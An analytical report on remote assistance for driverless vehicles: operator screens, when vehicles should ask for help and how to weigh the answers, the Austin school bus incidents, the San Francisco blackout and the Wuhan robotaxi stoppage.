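Nick and colleagues also tested a third method, in which the operator only labels the obstacle as free, static or dynamic, and the vehicle works out the path. This took 28 seconds on average, compared with 34 for drawing and 36 for waypoints, though the difference was not statistically significant. Participants rated its workload the lowest. The operator makes the judgement that people are supposed to be better at, but one wrong label can affect everything the vehicle does next.

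The participants rated the front camera view essential, at 7 out of 7, and the mirror views at 5. Speed, sensor status, the map and passenger information scored below 3. Removing sensor status on this evidence would be a mistake, because no sensor failed in the study. Operators have little use for it until a camera is dirty or misaligned, when it may give them the best reason to doubt the vehicle.

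### Boxes around road users

A screen can also show what the vehicle has detected. In *Improving road user perception in adverse weather*, Schrank, Wilbrink and colleagues (2025) at the German Aerospace Center drew three-dimensional boxes on the video around the road users relevant to a left turn. Their 34 participants had fewer collisions when the boxes were shown, particularly in fog.

Schrank, Kaas and colleagues (2026), in *The effects of camera perspective and augmentation on performance*, repeated the test with 37 people and three camera views. A simulated shuttle had stopped at a busy junction because it was no longer receiving the traffic signal. Participants had to find a gap in the oncoming traffic and press a button to start the turn. In half of the 24 trials, fog reduced visibility to 25 metres, which an oncoming car at 40 km/h covers in just over two seconds.

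The boxes again reduced collisions, and with them participants did about as well in fog as in clear weather. They also left more distance to oncoming vehicles and reported less mental effort, but took longer to decide. Schrank and colleagues think participants may have waited until they were sure they had seen everyone, or the boxes may have taken extra time to process. The camera view made no significant overall difference to collisions. In *User-Centered Development and Evaluation of an Adaptive and Modular Human-Machine Interface*, Schrank (2026) draws the same two conclusions from the wider research programme.

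This is fairly strong evidence that the boxes help when they are correct. Neither experiment was designed to test what happens when a box is missing or wrong, which is the most important question in fog. If the vehicle's sensors miss a cyclist 40 metres away, no box appears, and the operator cannot see the cyclist either. An operator who has learned that every road user gets a box will probably assume the space is clear, which is another case of reliance on silence.

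In clear weather, the operator can compare the boxes around detected objects with the video and catch a detection error. In dense fog, the operator mostly sees what the vehicle's sensors have found, so approval adds much less protection than it appears to. A company could reduce the risk by showing on the screen how far the sensors can reliably detect objects, and by not offering the turn for approval when that distance is too short.

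In clear conditions, boxes can also help operators learn how a vehicle fails. An operator who sees a pushchair without a box learns that the system can miss pushchairs. In *Visualizing Object Detection Algorithms in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Brandt, Brandenburg and colleagues pursue this idea by displaying object detection output to improve remote assistants' understanding of the vehicle.

### When explanations help

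The British rail signallers intervened less in their route-setting software if they said they understood it. This gives some support for showing operators the reasons for a vehicle's plan as well as the plan itself. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, make a similar case from 100 studies of autonomous ships, which people may supervise from shore. They argue that a system should present its decision, the reasoning behind it and the alternatives. They also propose that the display adjust what it explains, and when, to avoid overloading the operator, but this framework still needs testing.

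An explanation can improve an operator's decisions only if it helps them tell good plans from bad ones. "Stopped at traffic lights" does this fairly well, because the operator can check the video to see whether the light is red. "Proceeding because the path is clear" is much less useful, because a vehicle that had missed an obstacle would display the same message. That message might still make the operator more willing to approve the plan.

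Trust ratings and approval rates cannot distinguish these two kinds of explanation, because both kinds can make people agree with the system more. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of explanations for drone operators, uses a better test. Operators decide, see the system's advice and explanation, and then decide again. The researchers can measure how often people switch from a wrong answer to correct advice, and how often they keep a right answer when the advice is wrong.

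Suppose operators initially disagree with a vehicle 100 times, and the vehicle is right in 80 of those cases:

| Screen | Switch when the vehicle is right | Switch when the vehicle is wrong | Total agreement | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 65 | 75 |
| Informative explanation | 72 of 80 | 3 of 20 | 75 | 89 |
| Persuasive explanation | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 90 | 74 |

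Operators who see the persuasive explanation agree with the vehicle most often and make the fewest correct decisions. A company that judged its screens by how often operators approved the vehicles' plans would choose that explanation.

Operators' own sense of awareness can also mislead a designer. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), 18 people watched for hazards around a simulated car or drone, sometimes wearing a vest that vibrated to show where a hazard was. They rated their awareness higher with the vest than with four camera views alone, without extra workload, even when they wore the vest with the screens switched off. Some of the gain may be real, because the vest pointed straight at the hazards, but Wang and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that the questionnaire used for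 the awareness ratings is tied more closely to confidence than to accurate knowledge.

*Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) similarly argues that the satisfaction and agreement of people inside cars are poor evidence that their reliance is justified. It adds that when one interface presents several capabilities, people's confidence in one may affect how much they rely on another. On an operator's screen, accurate arrival times could make doubtful driving plans look more reliable than they are if both appear in the same polished style.

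### Confidence displays

A confidence display shows how likely the vehicle's plan is to be right, as a percentage, a colour or a word. It is useful if it sorts plans by their real chance of error. Suppose 10 of 1,000 plans are wrong, and the display marks 100 plans as doubtful, including 8 of the wrong ones. The chance of error is 8% among the doubtful plans and about 0.2% among the rest. If the operator should accept plans with less than a 1% chance of error, they can approve the 900 quickly and spend the time saved on the other 100.

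A confidence display that does not track errors is worse than none. Suppose 10 of 1,000 plans are wrong and the display marks 100 plans at random. About one marked plan would be wrong, so the error rate would be 1% in both groups and the operator would learn nothing from the marks. The operator would probably still check the 900 unmarked plans less carefully, though they would contain about nine of the ten errors.

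The company can check the displayed confidence against its own records of how often the plans turned out to be right. It should check situations such as roadworks, school streets and heavy rain separately, because a display can be accurate on average but far too confident in one of them. It should repeat these checks after each software update.

Even an accurate display won't reveal every error, because the confidence estimate often depends on the same sensors and software as the plan. If the software classifies a temporary traffic light as an ordinary lamp, it may assign high confidence to its plan to drive on. For such errors, the operator needs the video more than the percentage. The screen could show the video first and the confidence only after the operator has formed a view. This makes each review a little longer, so it is probably best kept for cases where a wrong approval could injure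 someone.

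## When should a vehicle ask for help, and how far should it trust the answer?

An operator has to judge whether a vehicle's plan is sound, and the vehicle's software has to determine when an operator's answer is worth requesting and how much weight to give it.

A vehicle should ask for help when the answer is likely to improve its next move enough to outweigh drawbacks such as using the operator's time and delaying the vehicle and the traffic behind it. Asking is useless if the vehicle would do the same thing whatever the operator said.

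Suppose a vehicle has stopped for an object that fills the lane, and its software estimates a 20% chance that the object is solid. Hitting a solid object would be as bad as a 1,000-minute delay. A field worker would take 20 minutes to arrive, and asking an operator would add 1 minute. Operators identify such objects correctly 98% of the time.

Driving on without asking would lose 200 minutes on average, and waiting for the field worker would lose 20. If the vehicle asks and follows the answer, there is a 0.4% chance that it hits a solid object the operator mistook for a bag, which adds 4 minutes on average. There is also a 21% chance that the operator calls the object solid and the vehicle waits for the field worker, which adds about 4 more. Including the minute for the question, asking loses about 9 minutes and is clearly the best choice. But if the software estimates only a 0.1% chance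 of a solid object, driving on loses 1 minute on average and asking loses 1.4, so the vehicle should drive on without asking.

A vehicle's request for help is more disruptive when other vehicles are waiting for the same operator. Operators who get many needless requests may also respond less to later ones, as they do with false alarms.

Waymo's vehicles keep working on a problem while they wait for an answer, so asking a question delays them little, but operators spend time on answers that arrive too late to matter. Waymo told Senator Markey that the number of requests is therefore a poor measure of its system's performance. That is fair, but the share of requests in which an answer changed the vehicle's plan would be a good measure, and Waymo keeps that share confidential.

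### A robot that asks when trust is low

The calculation so far leaves out the operator's trust in the vehicle. Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024), in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, made it a factor in a robot's decision to ask for help. Their robot was a simulated arm on wheels that picked items off grocery shelves. Participants supervised it through cameras while using a mouse to keep a cursor inside a moving ball.

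For each item, the robot either tried to pick it up alone or asked the participant to do it with a joystick. If the robot tried alone, the participant could let it continue or interrupt and take over. The robot succeeded 96% of the time when its path to the item was clear and 75% when something was in the way.

| What happened | Points for the team |
|---|---|
| The robot picked up the item alone | 3 |
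| The robot asked for help | 1 |
| The participant interrupted | 0 |
| The robot tried alone and failed | −4 |

Participants could earn up to half a point more on each trial by tracking the ball well.

Trust matters here because distrustful people interrupt. If nobody interrupts, an attempt at an obstructed item earns 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average, slightly more than the 1 point for asking. If the participant interrupts more than one attempt in five, the average falls below 1 and the robot does better to ask. (This leaves out the tracking task and any effect on later trials, both of which the researchers' own calculation included.)

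To predict interruptions, Mangalindan and Srivastava first had 11 students complete 60 trials each, with the robot asking for help at random. The students rated their trust on an 11-point scale after every trial. In the fitted model, trust after a trial is 0.92 times the previous trust, plus an amount that depends on what happened. For obstructed items, the model gives these changes:

| Event | Amount added | Trust of 5 becomes | Trust of 8 becomes |
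|---|---|---|---|
| The robot succeeds alone | 0.78 | 5.4 | 8.1 |
| The robot asks for help | 0.52 | 5.1 | 7.9 |
| The participant interrupts | −0.12 | 4.5 | 7.2 |
| The robot fails | −0.43 | 4.2 | 6.9 |

Mangalindan and Srivastava conclude that asking for help can repair and increase trust, but their numbers support this only when trust is below 6.5. Above that level, a request lowers trust slightly, though much less than a failure does.

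Under the resulting policy, the robot never asks about unobstructed items. It always asks about obstructed ones when the participant is tracking the ball poorly, which suggests that they are busy watching the robot and may interrupt. When the participant is tracking well, it asks about obstructed ones only if trust is low. The robot can't observe trust directly, so it estimates trust from the participant's interruptions and tracking scores.

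Five new participants tried this policy and one in which the robot never asked. The median score was 65.75 with the new policy and 57 without it, and interruptions fell from 23 to 16 across the group. With five people, these results are only suggestive. They also don't establish that trust was responsible for the improvement, because a robot that asked about every obstructed item might have done as well. Comparing the new policy with that one would be more informative.

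The policy would need changes before a company used it on the road. It asks the fewest questions of the people who trust the robot most, which makes sense when a failure loses 4 points and an uninterrupted attempt is worth making. If a failure lost 100 points, an attempt at an obstructed item would average about −23, and the robot should ask no matter how much the supervisor trusted it. So when an error would be dangerous, the operator's trust should have little influence on whether the vehicle asks. Trust could still matter for minor questions at a company whose operators watch the vehicles and can step in. Waymo's operators don't watch, so they have little opportunity to interrupt.

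The experiment also gave the team a point whenever the robot asked for help, as if the human always did the job properly. But a vehicle that asks for information has to allow for a wrong answer.

### The Austin school bus

At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle was heading east on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas. A school bus had stopped on the other side of the undivided road to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop in this situation. The fullest public account of what followed is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents.

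The Waymo vehicle was the first to stop for the bus. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo vehicle sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by, and an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo vehicle drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. There was no crash.

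The vehicle responded correctly at first but abandoned that response after a remote agent gave it a wrong answer. The agent may have inferred that the signals were off because four human drivers had already ignored them and driven past. This is a guess, because the NTSB has not said what the agent saw or how long they looked.

About half of Waymo's remote assistance agents work in the Philippines. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, objects that distance adds delay and that these agents don't need a US driving licence. It then asks whether the agent in the Austin case held a US licence and whether a slow connection had given them outdated information, but it doesn't mention that NTSB places the agent in Michigan.

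Neither explanation looks strong. Waymo puts the typical one-way delay at 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. The bus was signalling when the vehicle stopped and was still signalling when it drove off. A delay that short would not have hidden the signals, although a frozen picture might have. The question was also about what was visible, and a licence does little to help with that. One error in Michigan doesn't show that agents in the Philippines do equally well. Comparing error rates on the same type of question would give much better evidence than either the licence or the distance.

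### What investigators have found since

NTSB had not issued a finding of probable cause by early December 2026. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months and warned against predicting its conclusions about the root cause. NTSB is also investigating a Waymo vehicle that passed another stopped school bus in Austin on March 25, 2026, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

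Waymo blamed its software for similar mistakes its vehicles had made before. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company explains that its vehicles sometimes stopped for a school bus, then drove on because the software calculated that they might be in its way. This began after a software release in August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. Waymo finished updating all 3,067 affected vehicles on November 17, eight weeks before the incident on East Oltorf Street.

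On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a review of whether that update worked, because most of the reported school bus incidents happened after it. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

That is encouraging, though the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires somebody to witness or record the violation. Koopman notes that most of the reports come from Austin because its school buses carry enforcement cameras. In a city without those cameras, an agent's wrong answer about a bus could easily go unnoticed outside the company.

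The recall is a reason not to conclude that the vehicle should always make the final decision about school buses. In the autumn of 2025, a vehicle might have done better by asking an agent and getting a correct answer than by acting on its own reasoning, although in January 2026 acting on its own reasoning was better than asking.

### Do vehicles reject unsafe advice?

Markey's office reports that every company gave an assurance that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this. (Tesla's published letter describes limits on speed and connection quality but doesn't actually contain such an assurance.) The companies' wording varies in ways that matter here:

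| Company | What it told the senator |
|---|---|
| Waymo | The ADS is designed to refuse unsafe path suggestions, and the company checks this in every software release |
| Motional | The vehicle will not proceed if it detects a safety risk, such as an object in the planned path |
| Nuro | The system is designed to override inputs that could create a safety risk |
| Aurora | The system would not accept a recommendation that is unsafe |
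| Zoox | The robotaxi would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk |

Waymo's promise is about *paths*, which a vehicle can check for obstacles with its own sensors even when the operator is mistaken.

An answer about what something *is* can disable that check. Suppose the software has a rule against passing a school bus with active signals, and a remote operator wrongly answers "No" when asked whether the signals are active. If the software accepts the answer, the rule no longer applies and the clear lane ahead looks safe. The vehicle can then drive past the bus even though its software is working as designed. Zoox's promise to reject guidance that "conflicts with reality" has the same limit, since a vehicle can only compare guidance with its own estimate of reality.

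This is an inference about how such a system could fail, and NTSB has not confirmed that it happened in Austin. At least three explanations fit the published sequence:

- The agent's answer replaced the vehicle's own estimate.
- The system combined the two, but its own estimate was weak enough for a "No" to tip the balance.
- The vehicle resolved the question itself and would have driven on without the answer.

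The third explanation is less likely because the vehicle moved after the reply, although Waymo says its vehicles resolve most questions before an answer arrives. If the first explanation is correct, the system needs to weigh answers differently. If the second is correct, it needs better perception or more accurate agents, and if the third is correct, it needs a software fix unrelated to agents.

In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent about six weeks before the incident, NHTSA told Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around school buses and the criteria the ADS or an agent uses to determine that a vehicle may proceed.

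Even if a vehicle accepts a wrong answer, its collision avoidance still offers some protection. According to Waymo's recall report, its vehicles could still detect and avoid people while passing stopped school buses. That lowers the chance of hitting a child, but it is a poor substitute for waiting. The law requires drivers to stop because a child can run out from behind a bus too late for anyone to brake.

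The Austin case shows that the broader assurance, that a vehicle will not act on any dangerous advice, doesn't hold for Waymo, though it doesn't show that vehicles fail to reject unsafe paths. The other companies may have the same weakness wherever an operator's answer can change how the vehicle classifies a scene.

### How much should a "No" count?

A vehicle can treat an operator's answer as evidence instead of either obeying or ignoring it. It can combine the answer with the evidence it already has using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability.

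Take an invented case. A vehicle is 90% sure that a school bus's signals are active, and agents answer this question correctly 98% of the time, whether the signals are on or off. In 1,000 such encounters:

- The signals are active 900 times, and the agent wrongly says "No" in 18 of them.
- The signals are off 100 times, and the agent correctly says "No" in 98 of them.

The vehicle therefore receives 116 "No" answers, and the signals are active in 18 of those cases (about 16%). An agent who is wrong 2% of the time overall is wrong much more often when they contradict a vehicle that had good grounds for its view.

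Whether 16% is low enough depends on how much worse it is to pass a bus with active signals than to wait needlessly. If it is 100 times as bad, the vehicle should pass only when the chance that the signals are active is below 1 in 101, or about 1%, so it should stay where it is. A single "No" would justify driving on only if an illegal pass were less than about 5.4 times as bad as a needless wait.

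The right response to the same answer depends heavily on what the vehicle believed beforehand:

| Chance that the signals are active, before asking | After a "No" | What the vehicle should do |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | Proceed |
| 33% | 1% | Borderline |
| 50% | 2% | Wait |
| 90% | 16% | Wait |
| 99% | 67% | Wait |

When there is a 90% chance that passing is illegal, the vehicle should wait whichever answer the human agent gives, so asking a single question doesn't help. If the vehicle always waits, 1,000 encounters produce 100 needless waits. If it always obeys the agent, they produce 2 needless waits and 18 illegal passes, which are as bad as about 1,800 needless waits. Obeying a highly accurate agent is therefore 18 times worse than not asking, only because the vehicle gives the answer too much weight.

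Real numbers would be harder to obtain. The vehicle's 90% estimates have to be right about nine times in ten for this type of scene. A company would also need to know how often its agents miss active signals, because their average accuracy over all questions is a poor guide to this. Agents also look through the vehicle's own cameras, so if low sun washes out the red lights, the software and the agent may both be wrong, and the agent's answer adds less information than it does in the calculation.

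The threshold must also depend on where the vehicle is. Waiting at a school bus is usually tolerable because the bus will soon fold its stop arms, ending the uncertainty. In a fast lane, where a stopped vehicle is a hazard, the threshold should be much higher than 1%.

### Asking in a way that catches errors

Waymo's question in Austin combined two questions, whether the object was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so a "No" could be a denial of either. An agent who couldn't make out the signals might also have answered "No" for lack of a better option, though the NTSB doesn't say which replies were available. A more neutral question would be what the red lights and stop arms were doing, with the options "flashing or extended", "off and folded" and "can't tell". If anything, the original wording leaned towards "Yes", so a leading question is an unlikely cause of this error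 and ambiguity is a more plausible one.

The vehicle could also show the agent its evidence, for example by enlarging the part of the picture where it has detected a stop arm. In the closest experiments, at the German Aerospace Center, boxes around other road users helped people make safer decisions about a turn. The boxes were correct and the task was different, so the results support this idea only indirectly.

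As with a confidence display, the agent should answer first and needs to see the vehicle's evidence only if the two disagree. An agent who sees the evidence before answering may go along with the vehicle, and a vehicle that treats this agreement as new evidence counts its own estimate twice. In Austin, the vehicle would have responded to the "No" before moving, with a second prompt that pointed to the stop arms.

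When an error could kill someone, a second agent could answer without seeing the first reply. In the 90% example, two independent "No" answers reduce the chance that the signals are active from 16% to about 0.4%, low enough for the vehicle to proceed. But if half of the first agent's errors come from something that also misleads the second, such as glare, the chance is still about 8%. The second agent should have a different view where possible, such as another camera or a later moment. To limit the extra work, the system could ask for a second opinion only when the first answer would release the vehicle.

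The last safeguard is to check again before moving. The companies already describe such a check for paths, but it would also need to cover the reason for stopping. A vehicle that had stopped for a stop arm would look for the arm again and, if it was still out, stay put or send the question back, even if an agent had answered "No". This gives the agent's answer less weight, which is sensible when a false "No" is much worse than a short wait.

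The evidence for these measures is uneven. Experiments support asking for help selectively and showing correct detections, but they used small groups and different tasks. Only Waymo's own testing supports the check on paths. The support for neutral wording, second opinions and checking the signals again comes from the arithmetic and one incident. A company could test all three fairly cheaply by replaying recorded school bus encounters to its agents, including some in which the signals are hard to see, and counting how often each version would have let the vehicle proceed.

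## What happens when many vehicles need help at once, or the connection fails?

Asking two agents instead of one about a school bus doubles the staff time, and a vehicle that has lost its connection can't receive an answer from either. A company can manage both problems on an ordinary day. But on December 20, 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco, and Waymo's vehicles sent confirmation requests faster than its agents could reply.

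### Why vehicles fail together

Suppose 3,000 vehicles each ask for help once an hour, and each answer takes 30 seconds. That is 25 hours of work every hour, enough to keep 25 agents busy on average. If the requests were unrelated to each other, the hourly total would rarely differ from 3,000 by more than 4%, and a company with 70 agents on duty would seem to have far more than it needs.

But the vehicles in a fleet run the same software and drive the same streets, so whatever confuses one tends to confuse the others that meet it. A blackout, a flood or a faulty update can multiply requests within minutes. If requests triple to 9,000 an hour, the company needs 75 agents. With 70, it can answer only 8,400 an hour, and the queue keeps growing.

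If each vehicle stops until it gets an answer, the queue eventually levels off, because a waiting vehicle sends no new requests. The table shows roughly where the queue would level off with 3,000 vehicles and 70 agents.

| Requests per vehicle per hour of driving | Agents needed to keep up | Vehicles stopped for an answer | Wait before help begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | Almost none |
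| 3 | 75 | 200 | 1 minute |
| 6 | 150 | 1,600 | 11 minutes |
| 10 | 250 | 2,160 | 15 minutes |

Three times the usual number of help requests would be a nuisance, but six times would stop more than half the fleet. This understates the problem, because stopped vehicles block others, which may then request help too.

### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo designs its vehicles to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a vehicle asks a remote agent to confirm that it can go and waits for the reply. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) says that 829 of its vehicles drove in the area where traffic lights failed between noon and 11 p.m. Some lights had failed by noon, but the company reports no notable trouble at them for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal, answers slowed, and some vehicles sat waiting at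 dark intersections. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m.

The vehicles made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% ended with the vehicle driving on by itself, and the rest ended with people retrieving it. Waymo points out that the count includes stops for ordinary congestion and other drivers' behaviour.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) also reports that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had happened at a different dark signal, more than three-quarters of the crossings would have involved no long stop. The vehicles could evidently handle most of these intersections, and some were probably waiting for permission they didn't need. The best test of this would be how often agents told a vehicle not to go, but neither of Waymo's accounts includes that figure. If agents almost always said yes, asking them delayed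 the vehicles and improved safety very little.

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation rule out of caution during its early deployment. With a small fleet, the rule would have taken little staff time even in a blackout, but a larger fleet needs a rule that accounts for the queue. In the earlier example of an object filling the lane, asking lost about 9 minutes on average because an answer took only 1 minute. With a 15-minute queue, asking would lose about 24 minutes, compared with 20 minutes for waiting for a field worker without asking.

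Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The 7,000 crossings support his view, although the rule that made vehicles ask for help and wait was presumably part of their software.

A poor connection may also have contributed. The power cut disrupted mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and a Waymo spokesperson quoted by LightSource said that the outage's effect on local connectivity had delayed some confirmations. In later accounts, Waymo attributed the delays to the surge in requests. Bystanders could not tell the two causes apart, and no public figures show how much each contributed.

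Suspending rides did not clear the streets quickly. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's police, fire and emergency departments, counts 42 reported incidents involving driverless vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Incidents peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension. A vehicle returning to its depot has to cross dark intersections, so it may still need answers from a remote operator.

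Waymo has since made two main changes. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, which should help because almost an hour passed between the surge and the suspension. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, so that vehicles there send requests less often.

The second change addresses the cause of the surge, but it shifts trust from the agent to the vehicle. During the power cut, police directed traffic by hand at some intersections, so a vehicle that crosses dark intersections more confidently also has to be good at noticing a police officer standing in one. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo recalled its robotaxis in November 2026 over problems with closed freeway lanes and manually controlled intersections.

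### Mass stoppages in 2026

On the evening of March 31, 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese internet company Baidu stopped in Wuhan, some in fast traffic. Police blamed a "system malfunction" without elaborating and said nobody was hurt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Caixin Global (2026) reports that a suspected system failure triggered safety stops and that minor collisions followed. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes videos of stopped cars being hit from behind.

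The Wuhan incident shows the risk of a fleet in which every vehicle responds to a fault by stopping and waiting for people, because one shared failure then creates a hundred separate rescues at once. It is weak evidence about vehicles that request advice too readily, since the reports describe a fault rather than a surge in requests.

Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that Waymo vehicles idling in San Francisco's holiday gridlock in July ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours. An agent's advice can't move a car with a flat battery, so a person or program watching the whole fleet needed to send the cars to charge earlier.

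Flooding stopped Waymo vehicles in San Francisco again on November 18, and the company paused its service. According to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026), several vehicles blocked intersections, apparently because they could not drive through the water or were avoiding it. It isn't clear whether they were waiting for agents. Staying out of the water may have been right. In May, Waymo had recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, and another later did the same in Atlanta. Programming vehicles to enter water more readily would clear the intersections, but some might then drive into deep water.

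### Delay on the link

Latency is the time information takes to travel between vehicle and operator. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey collected these one-way figures, in milliseconds:

| Company | Typical | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 | Not given |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 | Not given |
| Nuro | 200 | Not given |
| Motional | 300 from the vehicle, 80 to it | Not given |
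| Zoox | Not given | 333 |

Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. The senator's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and says that no research or federal standard sets a limit for remote assistance.

Motional doesn't allow remote driving. If it did, by the company's figures, a remote driver would see a child step into the road 300 milliseconds late, and the command to brake would take another 80 milliseconds to reach the vehicle. At 30 mph, the vehicle would travel about 5 metres in that time, not counting the driver's own reaction time. Delay also makes steering harder, because the driver corrects for a position the vehicle has already left. Seeing no immediate effect, the driver may turn the wheel further, which can make the vehicle weave.

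Network delay matters much less for a remote adviser than for a remote driver, because the ADS brakes and steers by itself. If an answer from Waymo takes 10 seconds in total, the extra 0.2 seconds or so for sending the question abroad hardly matters for most advice. A 15-minute queue is 3,600 times as long as a 250-millisecond delay.

Old information can still mislead an adviser. In half a second, a cyclist riding at 15 mph moves more than 3 metres, so a gap that looks clear on the screen may already have closed. Other answers, such as identifying an object as an empty bag, will still be true ten seconds later.

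A frozen picture is more dangerous than a slightly late one because a frozen view of an empty crossing looks just like a live view. The operator may confidently approve a turn, and nothing in their experience of the vehicle would help them notice the problem. A screen could help by showing the picture's age and hiding the picture when it gets too old.

The vehicle can also reject answers that arrive late. May Mobility says its system prevents expired commands from running. To protect against a frozen picture, the time limit has to start when the camera captures the image. If it starts when the operator presses the button, the vehicle will accept an answer based on an old picture as long as the answer arrives quickly.

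### When stopping is the hazard

A vehicle that loses contact usually falls back to a minimal risk condition, the stable stopped state described earlier. Motional's vehicles move to or stay in a safe position and come to a controlled stop. Waymo says its vehicles can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over.

Waymo and Zoox also run several operations centres, so that one can take over if another fails. Extra centres don't help when the mobile network near the vehicles is down, and they help with a surge in requests only if there are operators to staff them. To deal with surges more directly, Zoox says it tracks how busy its operators are and can bring in more of them or offer fewer robotaxis. Offering fewer robotaxis takes time to work, though, because the vehicles already on the road still need help.

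Senator Markey's office objects that the fallback assumes a vehicle can reach a safe place without guidance. The objection is fair when the vehicle asked for help because it couldn't find a way forward.

A vehicle can also be stable and stopped in a dangerous place. Some of the Wuhan cars stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. A driver approaching at 50 mph covers 22 metres a second and has little time to notice that a car ahead isn't moving. Traffic can usually get around one stopped vehicle, but a hundred may block the alternative routes.

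The right fallback therefore depends on what has failed. If a vehicle loses its connection but its sensors and driving software still work, it should normally continue to a shoulder, an exit or a quiet street. If its sensors or driving software have failed, stopping in the lane may be the only option. Vehicles that stop immediately in both cases will block traffic when only the network has failed.

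### Riders and emergency crews

Once a vehicle has stopped, the people around it may depend on reaching someone at the company. Waymo tells riders in a stuck car to stay seated with their seatbelts on, though they can choose to get out. When the car detects an interrupted trip, support staff contact the rider. Riders can also call support through the car's screen or the app.

In Wuhan, this kind of support broke down. One passenger's screen displayed a message that staff would arrive in about five minutes, but nobody came. The passenger pressed an SOS button, heard that help was on its way, and finally got out alone. Another passenger, Lu, said he spent nearly two hours on the ring road with trucks speeding past. According to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*, his video shows the in-car system repeatedly disconnecting his calls. A false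 promise of help is dangerous because it can lead a rider to stay in a car that other vehicles may hit.

Police and firefighters have a longer procedure. In San Francisco, fire crews first try to direct the vehicle with hand signals. If that fails, they speak to the company through the vehicle's external speaker and microphone. If the company can't reposition the vehicle remotely, it may release control so a firefighter can move it. Dispatchers at the city's 911 centre can also call a Waymo hotline.

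During the power cut they called it 31 times, for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes. SFMTA says they spent most of that time on hold, and one person stayed on the line for 53 minutes. The city's fire records describe three obstructions:

- At 2:20 p.m. firefighters reached the burning substation that had caused the outage and had to move a Waymo vehicle to make room for other crews.
- A Waymo vehicle blocked an ambulance that had set out at 5:14 p.m. Staff called the hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55 to ask when a field team would come. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
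- A vehicle blocked Grant Avenue as a fire crew headed to a building fire. A dispatcher called at 5:43 p.m. and was still on hold ten minutes later.

In its filing, Waymo mentions two cases in which emergency crews moved its vehicles, while the city found at least four and thinks its records miss others. The city says it can't fully separate the effect of the vehicles from that of the power cut. But the ambulance case is hard to attribute to the power cut alone, because the vehicle stood in the ambulance's path.

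SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo attributed the slow hotline to the same surge in vehicle requests. If so, the hotline slowed down just when crews most needed to reach an operator. Either separate hotline staff or a queue that puts urgent calls first would prevent this. With 70 agents each taking 30 seconds per answer, one becomes free about every half second, so an urgent request at the front would hardly wait. Urgent requests are hard to identify, though, because a vehicle may not detect that it is blocking an ambulance, so a call from a dispatcher is often the best evidence of urgency.

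Companies also rely on emergency crews to move stuck vehicles. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's emergency department, told a public hearing that responders were becoming "default roadside assistance" for these vehicles, Futurism reports. Waymo agreed at the hearing that responders are removing too many of its cars. A fleet plan that counts on firefighters to clear stuck vehicles will work worst in a disaster, when firefighters are needed elsewhere.

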